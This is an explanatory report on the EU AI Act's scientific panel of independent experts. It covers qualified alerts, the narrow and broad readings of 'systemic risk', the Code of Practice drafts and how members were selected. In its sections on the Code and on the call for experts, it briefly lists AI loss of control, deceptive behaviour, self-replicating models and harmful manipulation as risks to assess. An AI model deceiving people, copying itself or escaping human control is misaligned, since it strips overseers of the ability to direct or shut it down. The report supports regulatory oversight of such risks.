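# Should the EU AI Act scientific panel put catastrophic risks or fundamental-rights harms first?

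## What the scientific panel is and what it can do

The scientific panel of independent experts, which has up to 60 members, advises the European Commission on general-purpose AI models and can formally warn it about them. The members have limited time, so the question is whether they should look first at catastrophic risks or at harms to fundamental rights. Catastrophic risks here mean mass harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large-scale cyberattack or loss of human control over an AI system. Harms to fundamental rights include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.

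The panel exists because of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. SpringLex's online copy of the law, *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market.

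Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk" (its legal definition covers both public safety and fundamental rights), report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out these extra duties. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, runs the site.

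The AI Office supervises the providers. It is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, so the Act treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. It is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the office's enforcement powers began. Outside experts therefore supply much of the expertise that the office would otherwise have to hire.

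### The tasks in Article 68

Article 68(3) of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces, contains the panel's list of tasks. On general-purpose models and the systems built on them, the panel is to:

- alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at EU level
- help develop tools and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks
- advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and on how to classify other models and systems
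- contribute to tools and templates

The panel also helps national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police most AI products, when they ask. It can assist with cross-border investigations and with the procedure the Commission uses to settle disputes over one country's measures against an AI system.

The list does not rank one kind of harm above another. The item on evaluation refers to "capabilities", a word that applies more naturally to tests of whether a model can write malware than to studies of how people are affected when a model sorts their job applications. But the item covers methods in general, and researchers also build benchmarks for bias.

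Members serve in a personal capacity for a renewable two-year term. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the "implementing regulation". Under it, the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat.

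The Commission adopted that regulation on 7 March 2025 and took applications from 16 June to 14 September. It appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). By then the duties of model providers had applied for ten months, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The panel therefore had two months to prepare before its warnings could lead to enforcement.

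The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Article 68 unchanged but widened the AI Office's remit to include exclusive supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning about a particular model. Members can start work on one at any time, without a request from the AI Office.

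Under *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that "a general-purpose AI model poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that "a general-purpose AI model meets the conditions referred to in Article 51".

The first ground is about danger and names no type of harm. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A model that gives usable help with a pathogen could meet the test. A model that discriminates across many products in many countries could also meet it in principle, if the panel can point to something concrete. The word "systemic" is not in the ground itself, but it appears in the title of Article 90 and in the matching task in Article 68, so the definition of systemic risk still affects how far the ground reaches.

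The second ground concerns classification, and the panel can use it without evidence of harm. Article 51 covers models with high-impact capabilities and models that the Commission judges equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to *Recital 113*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the purpose is to make sure the AI Office hears of models that may belong in the systemic-risk class, such as one that a provider failed to report to the Commission. If the Commission then designates the model, the provider takes on the extra duties.

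From there the procedure runs as follows.

1. Members write the alert. It must give a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information that members gathered themselves.
2. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, not just of those who take part, so with 60 members it needs 31. Staying away has the same effect as voting against, unless the panel's rules of procedure allow a text to pass when nobody objects in time (a "silence procedure", which the rules may include).
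3. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. The clock counts from a *complete* alert, and the office can ask for more information, in which case the alert is incomplete until the answer arrives.
5. The AI Office either closes the alert or launches measures under Articles 91 to 93. Before launching any, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit.

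An alert thus requires a decision but not an investigation. In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 163* refers to alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but the operative text in Article 90(2) states only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the AI Office does not have to give reasons for closing an alert. The regulation's list of panel documents for publication does not mention alerts by name, so an outsider might never learn that the panel had sent one.

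The measures escalate. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from the provider. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model, either to check compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can investigate systemic risks only in models already in the systemic-risk class, so an alert about a less capable model might first require a decision to reclassify it. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

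None of these powers depends on an alert. The AI Office can evaluate a model "in particular" after an alert, so it can also act on its own information. The panel adds a reasoned case, backed by a majority of its independent experts, that comes with a deadline.

After the vote, if the AI Office launches a measure in response to an alert, three members (a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors) advise the Commission on it. The Commission can also appoint members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it do so directly, without the open call that other experts must go through. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and anything else available to the provider's own employees.

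The panel cannot fine a company or order it to do anything. The Commission holds those powers, and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If the matter is urgent and the Commission finds on first inspection that the provider has broken the law, it can also keep a model off the market while it prepares a case.

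### Asking for a company's documents

Experts who judge a model from public information alone will miss much of what its developer knows. For example, a rapporteur working on how to test models for cyberattack skills might want a company's unpublished results. The rapporteur has no legal power to demand them, but can ask the AI Office to have the Commission do so.

One third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must first authorise the request. The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the material and that the request goes no further than the task requires. The AI Office weighs this against the company's trade secrets and decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request, and the company risks a fine if its answers are incorrect or misleading. The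 AI Office also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and how it handled them.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors can read the documents that come back, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can withhold the documents even from them if it foresees a security or confidentiality problem. The other members may later have to vote on an alert based on documents they were not allowed to read.

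### Who sets the priorities

Most of the panel's agenda comes from the Commission. The Commission assigns members to tasks in consultation with the panel's chair, taking into account their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. It also appoints the chair, though on the panel's recommendation. National authorities send requests for help through the AI Office, which can reject them as unnecessary or disproportionate.

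The European Commission's implementing regulation lets panel members prepare alerts "or other tasks" on their own initiative, but it also makes this harder in two ways. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who draft an alert unprompted appear to do so unpaid. Only an appointed rapporteur can ask for company documents, so a self-appointed group would need the Commission to name a rapporteur before it could request any.

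Hearings need support from the fewest members. If three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with stakeholders on a specific theme, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Three members worried about discrimination or bioweapons can therefore put evidence on the public record if the chair agrees. They would need to persuade 28 other members to issue an alert based on that evidence.

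At the panel's meeting of 23 November 2026, the AI Office again presented the priorities for which it wanted scientific input, then invited members to propose their own topics "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. So advice about what the panel should put first is for both the Commission, which decides most of what the members get paid to study, and the members themselves, who decide what to warn about.

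### The Advisory Forum

The panel is separate from the Advisory Forum, a larger body through which companies, civil society and academia advise the European Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act. The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. Another five organisations hold permanent seats: the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and three European standards bodies.

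The Forum first met on 19 June 2026 and elected two co-chairs on 16 November. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who works on human rights in EU technology law at the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial ones. At the November meeting, the AI Office presented possible subjects for the Forum's advice, and members discussed AI companions (chatbots that people use for company) and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The scientific panel's chair and vice-chair also attended to explain the panel and explore how it could work with the Forum.

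The Forum includes a fundamental-rights agency and has a rights lawyer as co-chair, so it might seem the right place for rights questions, which would leave the panel free to focus on catastrophic risks. Some of the groups concerned are less sure that the Forum will serve them well. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a non-profit that works on the law governing civil society, describes the Forum as the only formal body under the Act with a mandated role for civil society, but counts only 36 non-profits among its 174 members. ECNL also asks whether the Forum will become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses".

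The Forum also lacks the panel's legal power to issue qualified alerts. It gives opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board requests them. If its members believe a model is harming people's rights on a large scale, they can bring their evidence to a hearing of the scientific panel, but an alert would still need the support of 31 panel members.

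## What the AI Act means by systemic risk

Before 31 members of the panel back an alert about discrimination or any other harm, they will want to know whether the harm counts as a "systemic risk". Article 3(65) of the Act defines the term in a single sentence, which mentions fundamental rights but also ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act's negotiators and the experts who drafted its Code of Practice have disagreed about how much this tie limits the coverage of fundamental rights. The Code is a voluntary rulebook that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

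### The definition, clause by clause

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints the definition and treats three parts of it as essential, so a risk has to meet all three to count as systemic.

First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A capability that counts as high-impact one year may therefore be ordinary a few years later.

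Second, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from a model's reach, for example because many companies build on it, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition gives fundamental rights the same standing as public health. It refers to the market, even for a risk such as a pandemic, because the Act is an internal-market law. The Act's first recital, in the Council of the EU's copy, combines its internal-market aim with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

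Third, the impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them.

Under Article 51, the Commission can add a model to the systemic-risk class if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The criteria include the number of business users and end-users (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*). A model can therefore enter the class partly because many people use it. Its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, as defined in Article 3(65).

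The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, lists many examples of systemic risk. They include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also include "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies", disinformation, and harm to privacy that threatens democratic values. The list does not rank either group above the other. According to Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors, one of whom worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer, the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI. A recital helps a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

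### The narrow reading and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it comes from what distinguishes the most advanced models. The best argument for this reading is that "specific to" must mean something. If any large-scale harm to rights were enough, the legislators could have left out the first clause. Harm to fundamental rights appears later in the sentence, as one way a risk that already meets the first condition can have a significant impact. The preamble also gives some support. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

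The nine independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter take this view. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

CDT Europe, the Brussels office of a digital-rights non-profit, made the main case against the narrow reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It objects that this reading puts every risk through two tests. The model must qualify for the systemic-risk class, and the risk must relate to the capabilities that qualified the model. CDT Europe considers the second test unnecessary because a model that qualifies is already likely to have a large impact. That is a reasonable policy argument,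 but the Act's definition includes the second test.

CDT Europe's other reply is stronger, because there it accepts the test and argues that some rights risks pass it. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it. This is evidence that a harm to rights can grow with capability, but it doesn't show that only the most advanced models cause that harm.

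On the broad reading, a risk can be systemic because a highly capable model spreads it widely, even if weaker models cause the same kind of harm. Supporters can cite the words "fundamental rights" in the definition, as well as recital 110's mention of discrimination and its statement that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach". They can also cite recital 111, where the sentence that ties systemic risk to high capabilities also includes a model with a significant market impact "due to its reach". CDT Europe adds that providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. On this view, it would be strange if providers had to report such harm afterwards but could ignore the risk of it beforehand.

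On the narrow reading, reach explains how an impact becomes significant, but the first condition still applies. The mention of fundamental rights still has a purpose under this reading. For instance, a model that is unusually good at manipulating voters threatens their rights through an advanced capability.

The narrow reading is stronger on the wording alone, because the broad one makes "specific to" almost redundant. But "specific" could mean either that only the most advanced capabilities create the risk, or that those capabilities make an existing risk materially worse. The second meaning could include some cases of discrimination and loss of privacy, if there is evidence that those capabilities made them materially worse.

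### How the Code changed from draft to draft

The Act requires the Code to help identify the types of systemic risk, so its drafters had to take a position on which risks count as systemic. Nearly 1,000 participants commented across four versions.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify more |
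| Second draft, December 2024 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of human oversight, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider a second tier, including privacy and infrastructure |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | An optional list, now including discrimination |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must look for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

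The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered discrimination from high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people, and from models that pass "illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems", but left out deliberate misuse. In a note in the same draft, the AI Office warned that systemic risk needs one meaning for all providers, including those that never sign the Code, and that the list might fit better in its own guidelines.

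The third draft, which the Commission released on 11 March 2025 (European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025)), moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". According to CDT Europe, providers had to consider a risk on this list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. Providers also no longer had to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable one, for risks on the list. Besides harms to rights, the optional list included major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure.

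### The drafters' reasons and the objections

The drafters' main practical reason was that other rules deal better with these risks. They named the Act's own provisions on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT Europe reviewed them and found gaps in each.

- Many products built on a powerful model fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Even for high-risk products, the developer must manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information. A bias in the underlying model may be beyond its control.
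- Regulators were still working out how the GDPR applies to AI models, case by case.
- The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and has no such duty.

The first gap exists, but it is somewhat smaller than CDT Europe suggests. A company that sells hiring software cannot retrain someone else's model, but it can test the results, adjust how the software uses them, or choose another model. It needs information about the model to do this well, and CDT Europe also complains that the draft gave such companies too little.

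*Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, answered three further arguments for the draft. Its signatories included 5Rights, ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT Europe and The Future Society.

One argument was that many harms to rights arise in finished products, so product developers should handle them. The signatories replied that model developers' training choices also cause such harms, and that the Act requires those developers to assess systemic risks whatever duties others have. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared the models to car engines, which regulators hold to a safety standard instead of certifying each vehicle.

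Another argument for the draft was convenience, because it stayed close to the safety frameworks that many AI companies already had. The signatories answered that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made no meaningful attempt to deal with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Using those frameworks to set the scope would write the companies' existing priorities into the law.

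The signatories' last argument concerned the narrow reading itself. They relied on a letter of 25 March 2025 from the Act's negotiators, including the rapporteur who had led the Parliament's work on the law. The negotiators wrote that they had never intended to make it voluntary to address these risks, and that narrowing the agreement afterwards is "dangerous, undemocratic and creates legal uncertainty", as Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reported. According to Fortune (2025), they also worried that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. The letter is good evidence of what these negotiators thought they had agreed, but a weaker guide to the law, because they wrote it after the Act was adopted and a court would start from the text.

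Some of the criticism came from industry. In its *EU AI Act* comments, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, repeated concerns it had been raising since the first draft about the choice of mandatory risks. It wanted companies to focus on "risks that present more immediate concerns".

### What the final Code requires

The final text of 10 July 2025 kept the four mandatory risks and dropped the optional list. Every signatory must assess these four:

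- CBRN: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious actors to develop.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

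Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the mandatory four. According to Samwald and colleagues, a provider first lists potentially systemic risks that its model could pose, working from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Those risks go through the same steps as the mandatory four: analysis, a decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and further safeguards if it is not.

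A provider can therefore examine discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model, but it cannot do that with bioweapons. The test still requires a risk to be "specific to high-impact capabilities", and the Code does not define "specific". The Code treats whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach as contributing factors, alongside speed, irreversibility and a few others.

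In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcomed the Code's final version because it "does not distinguish between systemic risks". That overstates the change, since four risks still have a special status, but the duty to search for risks is much firmer than in March. Torchio and Goodger wanted the next review, due by 2027, to add rights risks such as discrimination to the list. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the European Parliament's AI working group, accepted the Code as a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. The drafters asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Code is dated 10 July 2025 in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists the Commission's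 guidelines and codes up to July 2026.

The panel applies the Act and is not bound by the Code, but it can influence how providers use the Code. When providers compile their lists of possible risks, they must take into account relevant information that the panel sends them or publishes. Even without issuing an alert, the panel could therefore affect what providers examine by sharing a good method for measuring discrimination across products.

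### Four test cases

The scientific panel can issue an alert on two grounds. The first, a concrete risk at EU level, can apply to any general-purpose model. The second, that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, matters mainly for models the Commission has not yet classified.

Suppose that a model gives a novice enough help to make a dangerous pathogen. Both readings make this a systemic risk if the help depends on advanced capabilities, and the Code lists it. The spread "across the value chain" in the definition fits less easily, because a single attack could do the damage. But the risk does spread in the sense that everyone with access to the model, or to a product built on it with weak safeguards, could get the same help. Test results could support an alert on the first ground. If the provider trained the model with less computing power than the threshold, the panel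 could also use the second ground and argue that the model's capabilities are equivalent. On a strict narrow reading, the risk would stop being systemic once ordinary models could give the same help, because it would no longer be specific to the most advanced ones, even though it would be more widespread.

If one company's hiring tool, built on a general-purpose model, ranks women below equally qualified men, that is serious for applicants. It is not a systemic risk on either reading unless something more connects the bias to the model. The bias might come from the company's own data or instructions, and one product does not show that the harm is spreading at scale. The Act treats hiring software as a high-risk AI system, so the case goes first to the national authorities, which can ask the panel for help. Neither ground for an alert applies, because both concern the model. If tests traced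 the bias to the model, the tool would be the first evidence for a larger case.

The larger case is the same bias in thousands of products built on one model. This is the best example for supporters of the broad reading, because the harm is to a fundamental right and spreads across the value chain more literally than a pathogen does. The second draft of the Code covered it almost word for word. On the narrow reading, whether it counts as a systemic risk depends on evidence. If an older, weaker model produces the same bias, the risk is hardly specific to advanced capabilities. The link to those capabilities is more plausible if the bias becomes stronger or harder to detect as models improve, or if companies hand over decisions that earlier models could not make.

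The panel could try the first ground, which does not contain the word "systemic". The panel would need comparable tests of several products, preferably in several countries, indicating that the model is the source of the problem. The AI Office could still adopt the narrow reading and close the alert. The second ground could help with a popular model below the computing threshold, because the number of users counts towards equivalent impact. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors gave DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a model the Commission could designate this way. After designation, the provider would have to assess "systemic" risks but could still claim that bias is not one of them.

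Covert political persuasion at scale is easier to classify. It harms democracy and people's freedom to form their own opinions, yet the Code includes it among the four mandatory risks. The Code's description of harmful manipulation specifically covers influence that people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect". Such a campaign can count as a systemic risk on both readings if the model's skill at persuasion, deception or personal targeting makes it possible. The case is weaker on the narrow reading for a crude campaign that floods social media with copied messages, since that needs no advanced model. For an alert on the first ground, the panel could rely on controlled tests of the model's persuasiveness, or on a real campaign that investigators had traced to the model. It would not have to prove that the campaign changed an election result, because the Act's definition of systemic risk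 includes reasonably foreseeable effects. The panel could use the second ground if the model was not yet in the systemic-risk class but had equivalent capabilities or impact.

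## Who should sit on the panel, and who was chosen

Two experts could disagree about whether the same evidence of bias in thousands of products shows a systemic risk, because one reads the definition more broadly. The choice of members therefore affects which alerts can reach 31 votes. In October 2024 the Commission published draft rules for choosing members and asked for comments. A safety non-profit, a rights group, a society of computer scientists, an actuaries' association and a trade body for app developers all supported expertise beyond the purely technical, though they differed somewhat, mostly in emphasis. Members' ties to AI companies caused sharper disagreement.

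### How the wording changed

The Act requires experts with "up-to-date scientific or technical expertise" in AI. The Commission broadened this requirement in its draft regulation and again in the final one, but the call for applications shifted the emphasis back towards technical subjects.

| Text | Expertise required | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 68 | Scientific or technical | Not in the criterion |
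| Draft regulation, October 2024 | Multidisciplinary; scientific or technical | Included "as appropriate" |
| Final regulation, March 2025 | Multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary; scientific, technical or sociotechnical; related to AI or its impacts | Included "as appropriate" |
| Call for applications, June 2025 | The same kinds, shown in at least one of eight areas | Not in the general criterion, but named in two of the areas |

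The most important addition in the final text was "sociotechnical" expertise, meaning knowledge of how a technology and the people and institutions around it affect each other. Together with the reference to AI's impacts, it opened the panel to people who study how automated decisions affect benefit claimants but have never trained a model. "Interdisciplinary" was a smaller change. A panel of computer scientists and lawyers is already multidisciplinary, while "interdisciplinary" suggests people who combine fields in their own work.

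The words "as appropriate" stayed in, so the Commission had no duty to appoint any particular number of rights experts.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) then set out the eight areas:

1. evaluation of models' capabilities, tendencies and impacts, including fundamental-rights assessments
2. methods for assessing risk
3. technical safeguards and companies' risk management
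4. risks from misuse and deployment, including CBRN, manipulation, loss of control, discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights
5. offensive cyber capabilities
6. providers' own security, such as protecting model weights from theft
7. emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour and models that copy or improve themselves
8. measurement of the computing power used in training

Candidates needed expertise in only one area, so a specialist in discrimination could qualify under the fourth without knowing anything about malware. Offensive cyber capabilities had their own area, but rights and biosecurity did not. Discrimination and biosecurity both fell under the fourth area. The call set no minimum for any area, so it would have allowed a panel with no rights expert or one with no biosecurity expert.

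The Commission said it chose this focus because the rules on general-purpose models would soon apply and it needed people to help enforce them. That explains the entries on computing power and model security. It is a weaker reason for dropping fundamental rights and equality from the general criterion, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Even so, the call gave discrimination more prominence than the draft Code of Practice, whose drafters had moved it to the optional list three months earlier.

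The European Commission's short public notice, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), was less inclusive. Its examples of relevant fields were model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity, emerging systemic risks and computing power. It mentioned "AI impacts" but not fundamental rights. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects. These requirements favoured academics over people such as those who handle discrimination complaints, who may know more about how discrimination occurs.

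### What respondents wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) asked for the most technical detail. It wanted the regulation to name fields such as training methods, model testing, safety engineering and cybersecurity, arguing that this would attract better candidates. But its proposed wording also kept fundamental rights and equality, and added AI ethics and social sciences. It asked for "proportionate representation" across all these fields, with particular attention to whether the panel had enough technical depth to evaluate advanced models.

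Proportionate representation and technical depth can conflict when there are only 60 seats. The institute gives some idea of how it would choose when it explains that expertise should "target those domains presenting the greatest systemic risks", with enough breadth to cover the others, but this does not settle which risks are greatest.

The final regulation left out the institute's list of fields, though the call later named many of the same technical subjects. The draft also required a qualified majority for an alert. The institute argued that this would cause deadlock and that a simple majority was enough, and the Commission agreed to a simple majority. The change helps any group of members seeking an alert, whatever harm it concerns.

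The institute also wanted the secretariat to publish the panel's "priorities and focus areas" at the start of each term, including the capabilities and systemic risks the panel would examine. The European Commission left this out of the regulation's list of documents to be published. The institute wanted the panel to consult civil society, academia and industry whenever it prepared an alert, but hearings remained optional.

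In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, the European policy arm of a professional society for computer scientists, suggested adding expertise in ethics, law, socio-economic impacts and behavioural sciences, although its own members are mostly technical. The word "sociotechnical" in the final text goes some way towards this. The committee also wanted the Commission to define the panel's work before fixing its size, and questioned the limit of three experts per country because rare skills may be concentrated in a few places.

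The Actuarial Association of Europe noted that the draft went further than the Act, whose selection criteria do not mention fundamental rights, but supported the broader wording. The difference has limited effect, because a researcher who measures discrimination by AI systems has scientific expertise in AI under either text.

In *Feedback of ACT* (2024), the App Association, a trade body for small technology developers, welcomed the wording on rights and asked for experts who understood small businesses. The Commission did not add this requirement to the criteria. It would have been hard to combine with the independence rule, since many small developers provide AI systems and the panel cannot include providers' employees.

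Rights groups had less reason to fight over the draft's criteria because the draft already named fundamental rights as an area of expertise. In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, called the Commission's recognition of this expertise "commendable". Its demands were about conflicts of interest, deadlines and openness, which would affect work on any kind of risk. It did not ask for a quota of rights experts, or for the panel to put discrimination ahead of other risks.

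ICCL got part of what it wanted. The final regulation gives the AI Office two weeks to answer the panel's requests for documents, whereas the draft had no deadline. But it does not require the AI Office to publish its decisions and reasons, which ICCL had also proposed. The Commission also kept the references to trade secrets in the rules on document requests, which ICCL wanted to delete because members are already bound by professional secrecy.

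### Ties to AI companies

ICCL wanted any declared conflict of interest to make a candidate ineligible, but the final text moved away from that position. According to ICCL, the draft said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in an AI provider. The final version bans only jobs and compromising contracts with providers. Members must declare other interests, but these do not automatically disqualify them.

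ICCL had set out its reasons about six weeks before its submission, in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*. It argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission could not simply "manage" conflicts as they arose. It also warned that providers could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. This concern is practical as well as ethical, because a provider ordered to withdraw its model would have a strong incentive to look for a panel member with a link to a competitor.

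Kai Zenner, an adviser to a conservative member of the European Parliament, was more relaxed about industry ties. Writing in a personal capacity in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he observed that the best people in the field often have research grants or testing contracts from industry. He thought this acceptable if enough other members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

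Zenner's point about expertise is strong, because outside testers have often needed a company's cooperation to study its unreleased models. But the panel's impartiality as a group offers less protection against conflicts of interest than he suggests. Teams of three do much of the panel's work, and one member with a conflict has far more influence in a team that small than in a vote of 60. The Commission can reduce this risk when it assigns tasks.

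The declaration form covers some of the indirect influence that worried ICCL. Candidates declare jobs, consultancy and advisory roles from the previous five years, research support received by them or their institution, and current investments. The Commission has to publish the members' declarations, so outsiders can check them. Former employees of AI companies can join the panel. Miles Brundage, one of its two American members, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

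### Frontier specialists and national quotas

Zenner argued mainly for specialists in the most advanced models. He wanted people with "hands-on knowledge" of developments at the leading companies, especially independent evaluators who had discovered capabilities and risks themselves. In his view, earlier European expert groups had relied on AI generalists who followed public debates closely but had little contact with the technology. He also wanted members in their twenties and thirties, because he had seen younger experts do much of the work on the Code of Practice.

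This is a good description of who could help the AI Office test a new model for cyberattack skills, but it fits work on discrimination less well. A specialist in frontier models can test one for bias, but tracing how that bias affects hiring or lending requires knowing those sectors and equality law. Zenner objected to generalists and national quotas, which he said governments had pushed the Commission to accept. He did not argue against including rights experts.

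Under the regulation, at least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these 30 countries gets one to three seats. The Commission may leave a country without a seat if it has no suitable applicant, and may depart from the country rule if following it would leave important areas of expertise uncovered. When two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one of the under-represented gender.

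Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for this work, and urged the Commission to use the exception. In the end, the Commission appointed someone from every EU country and from Iceland and Norway, leaving only Liechtenstein without a member.

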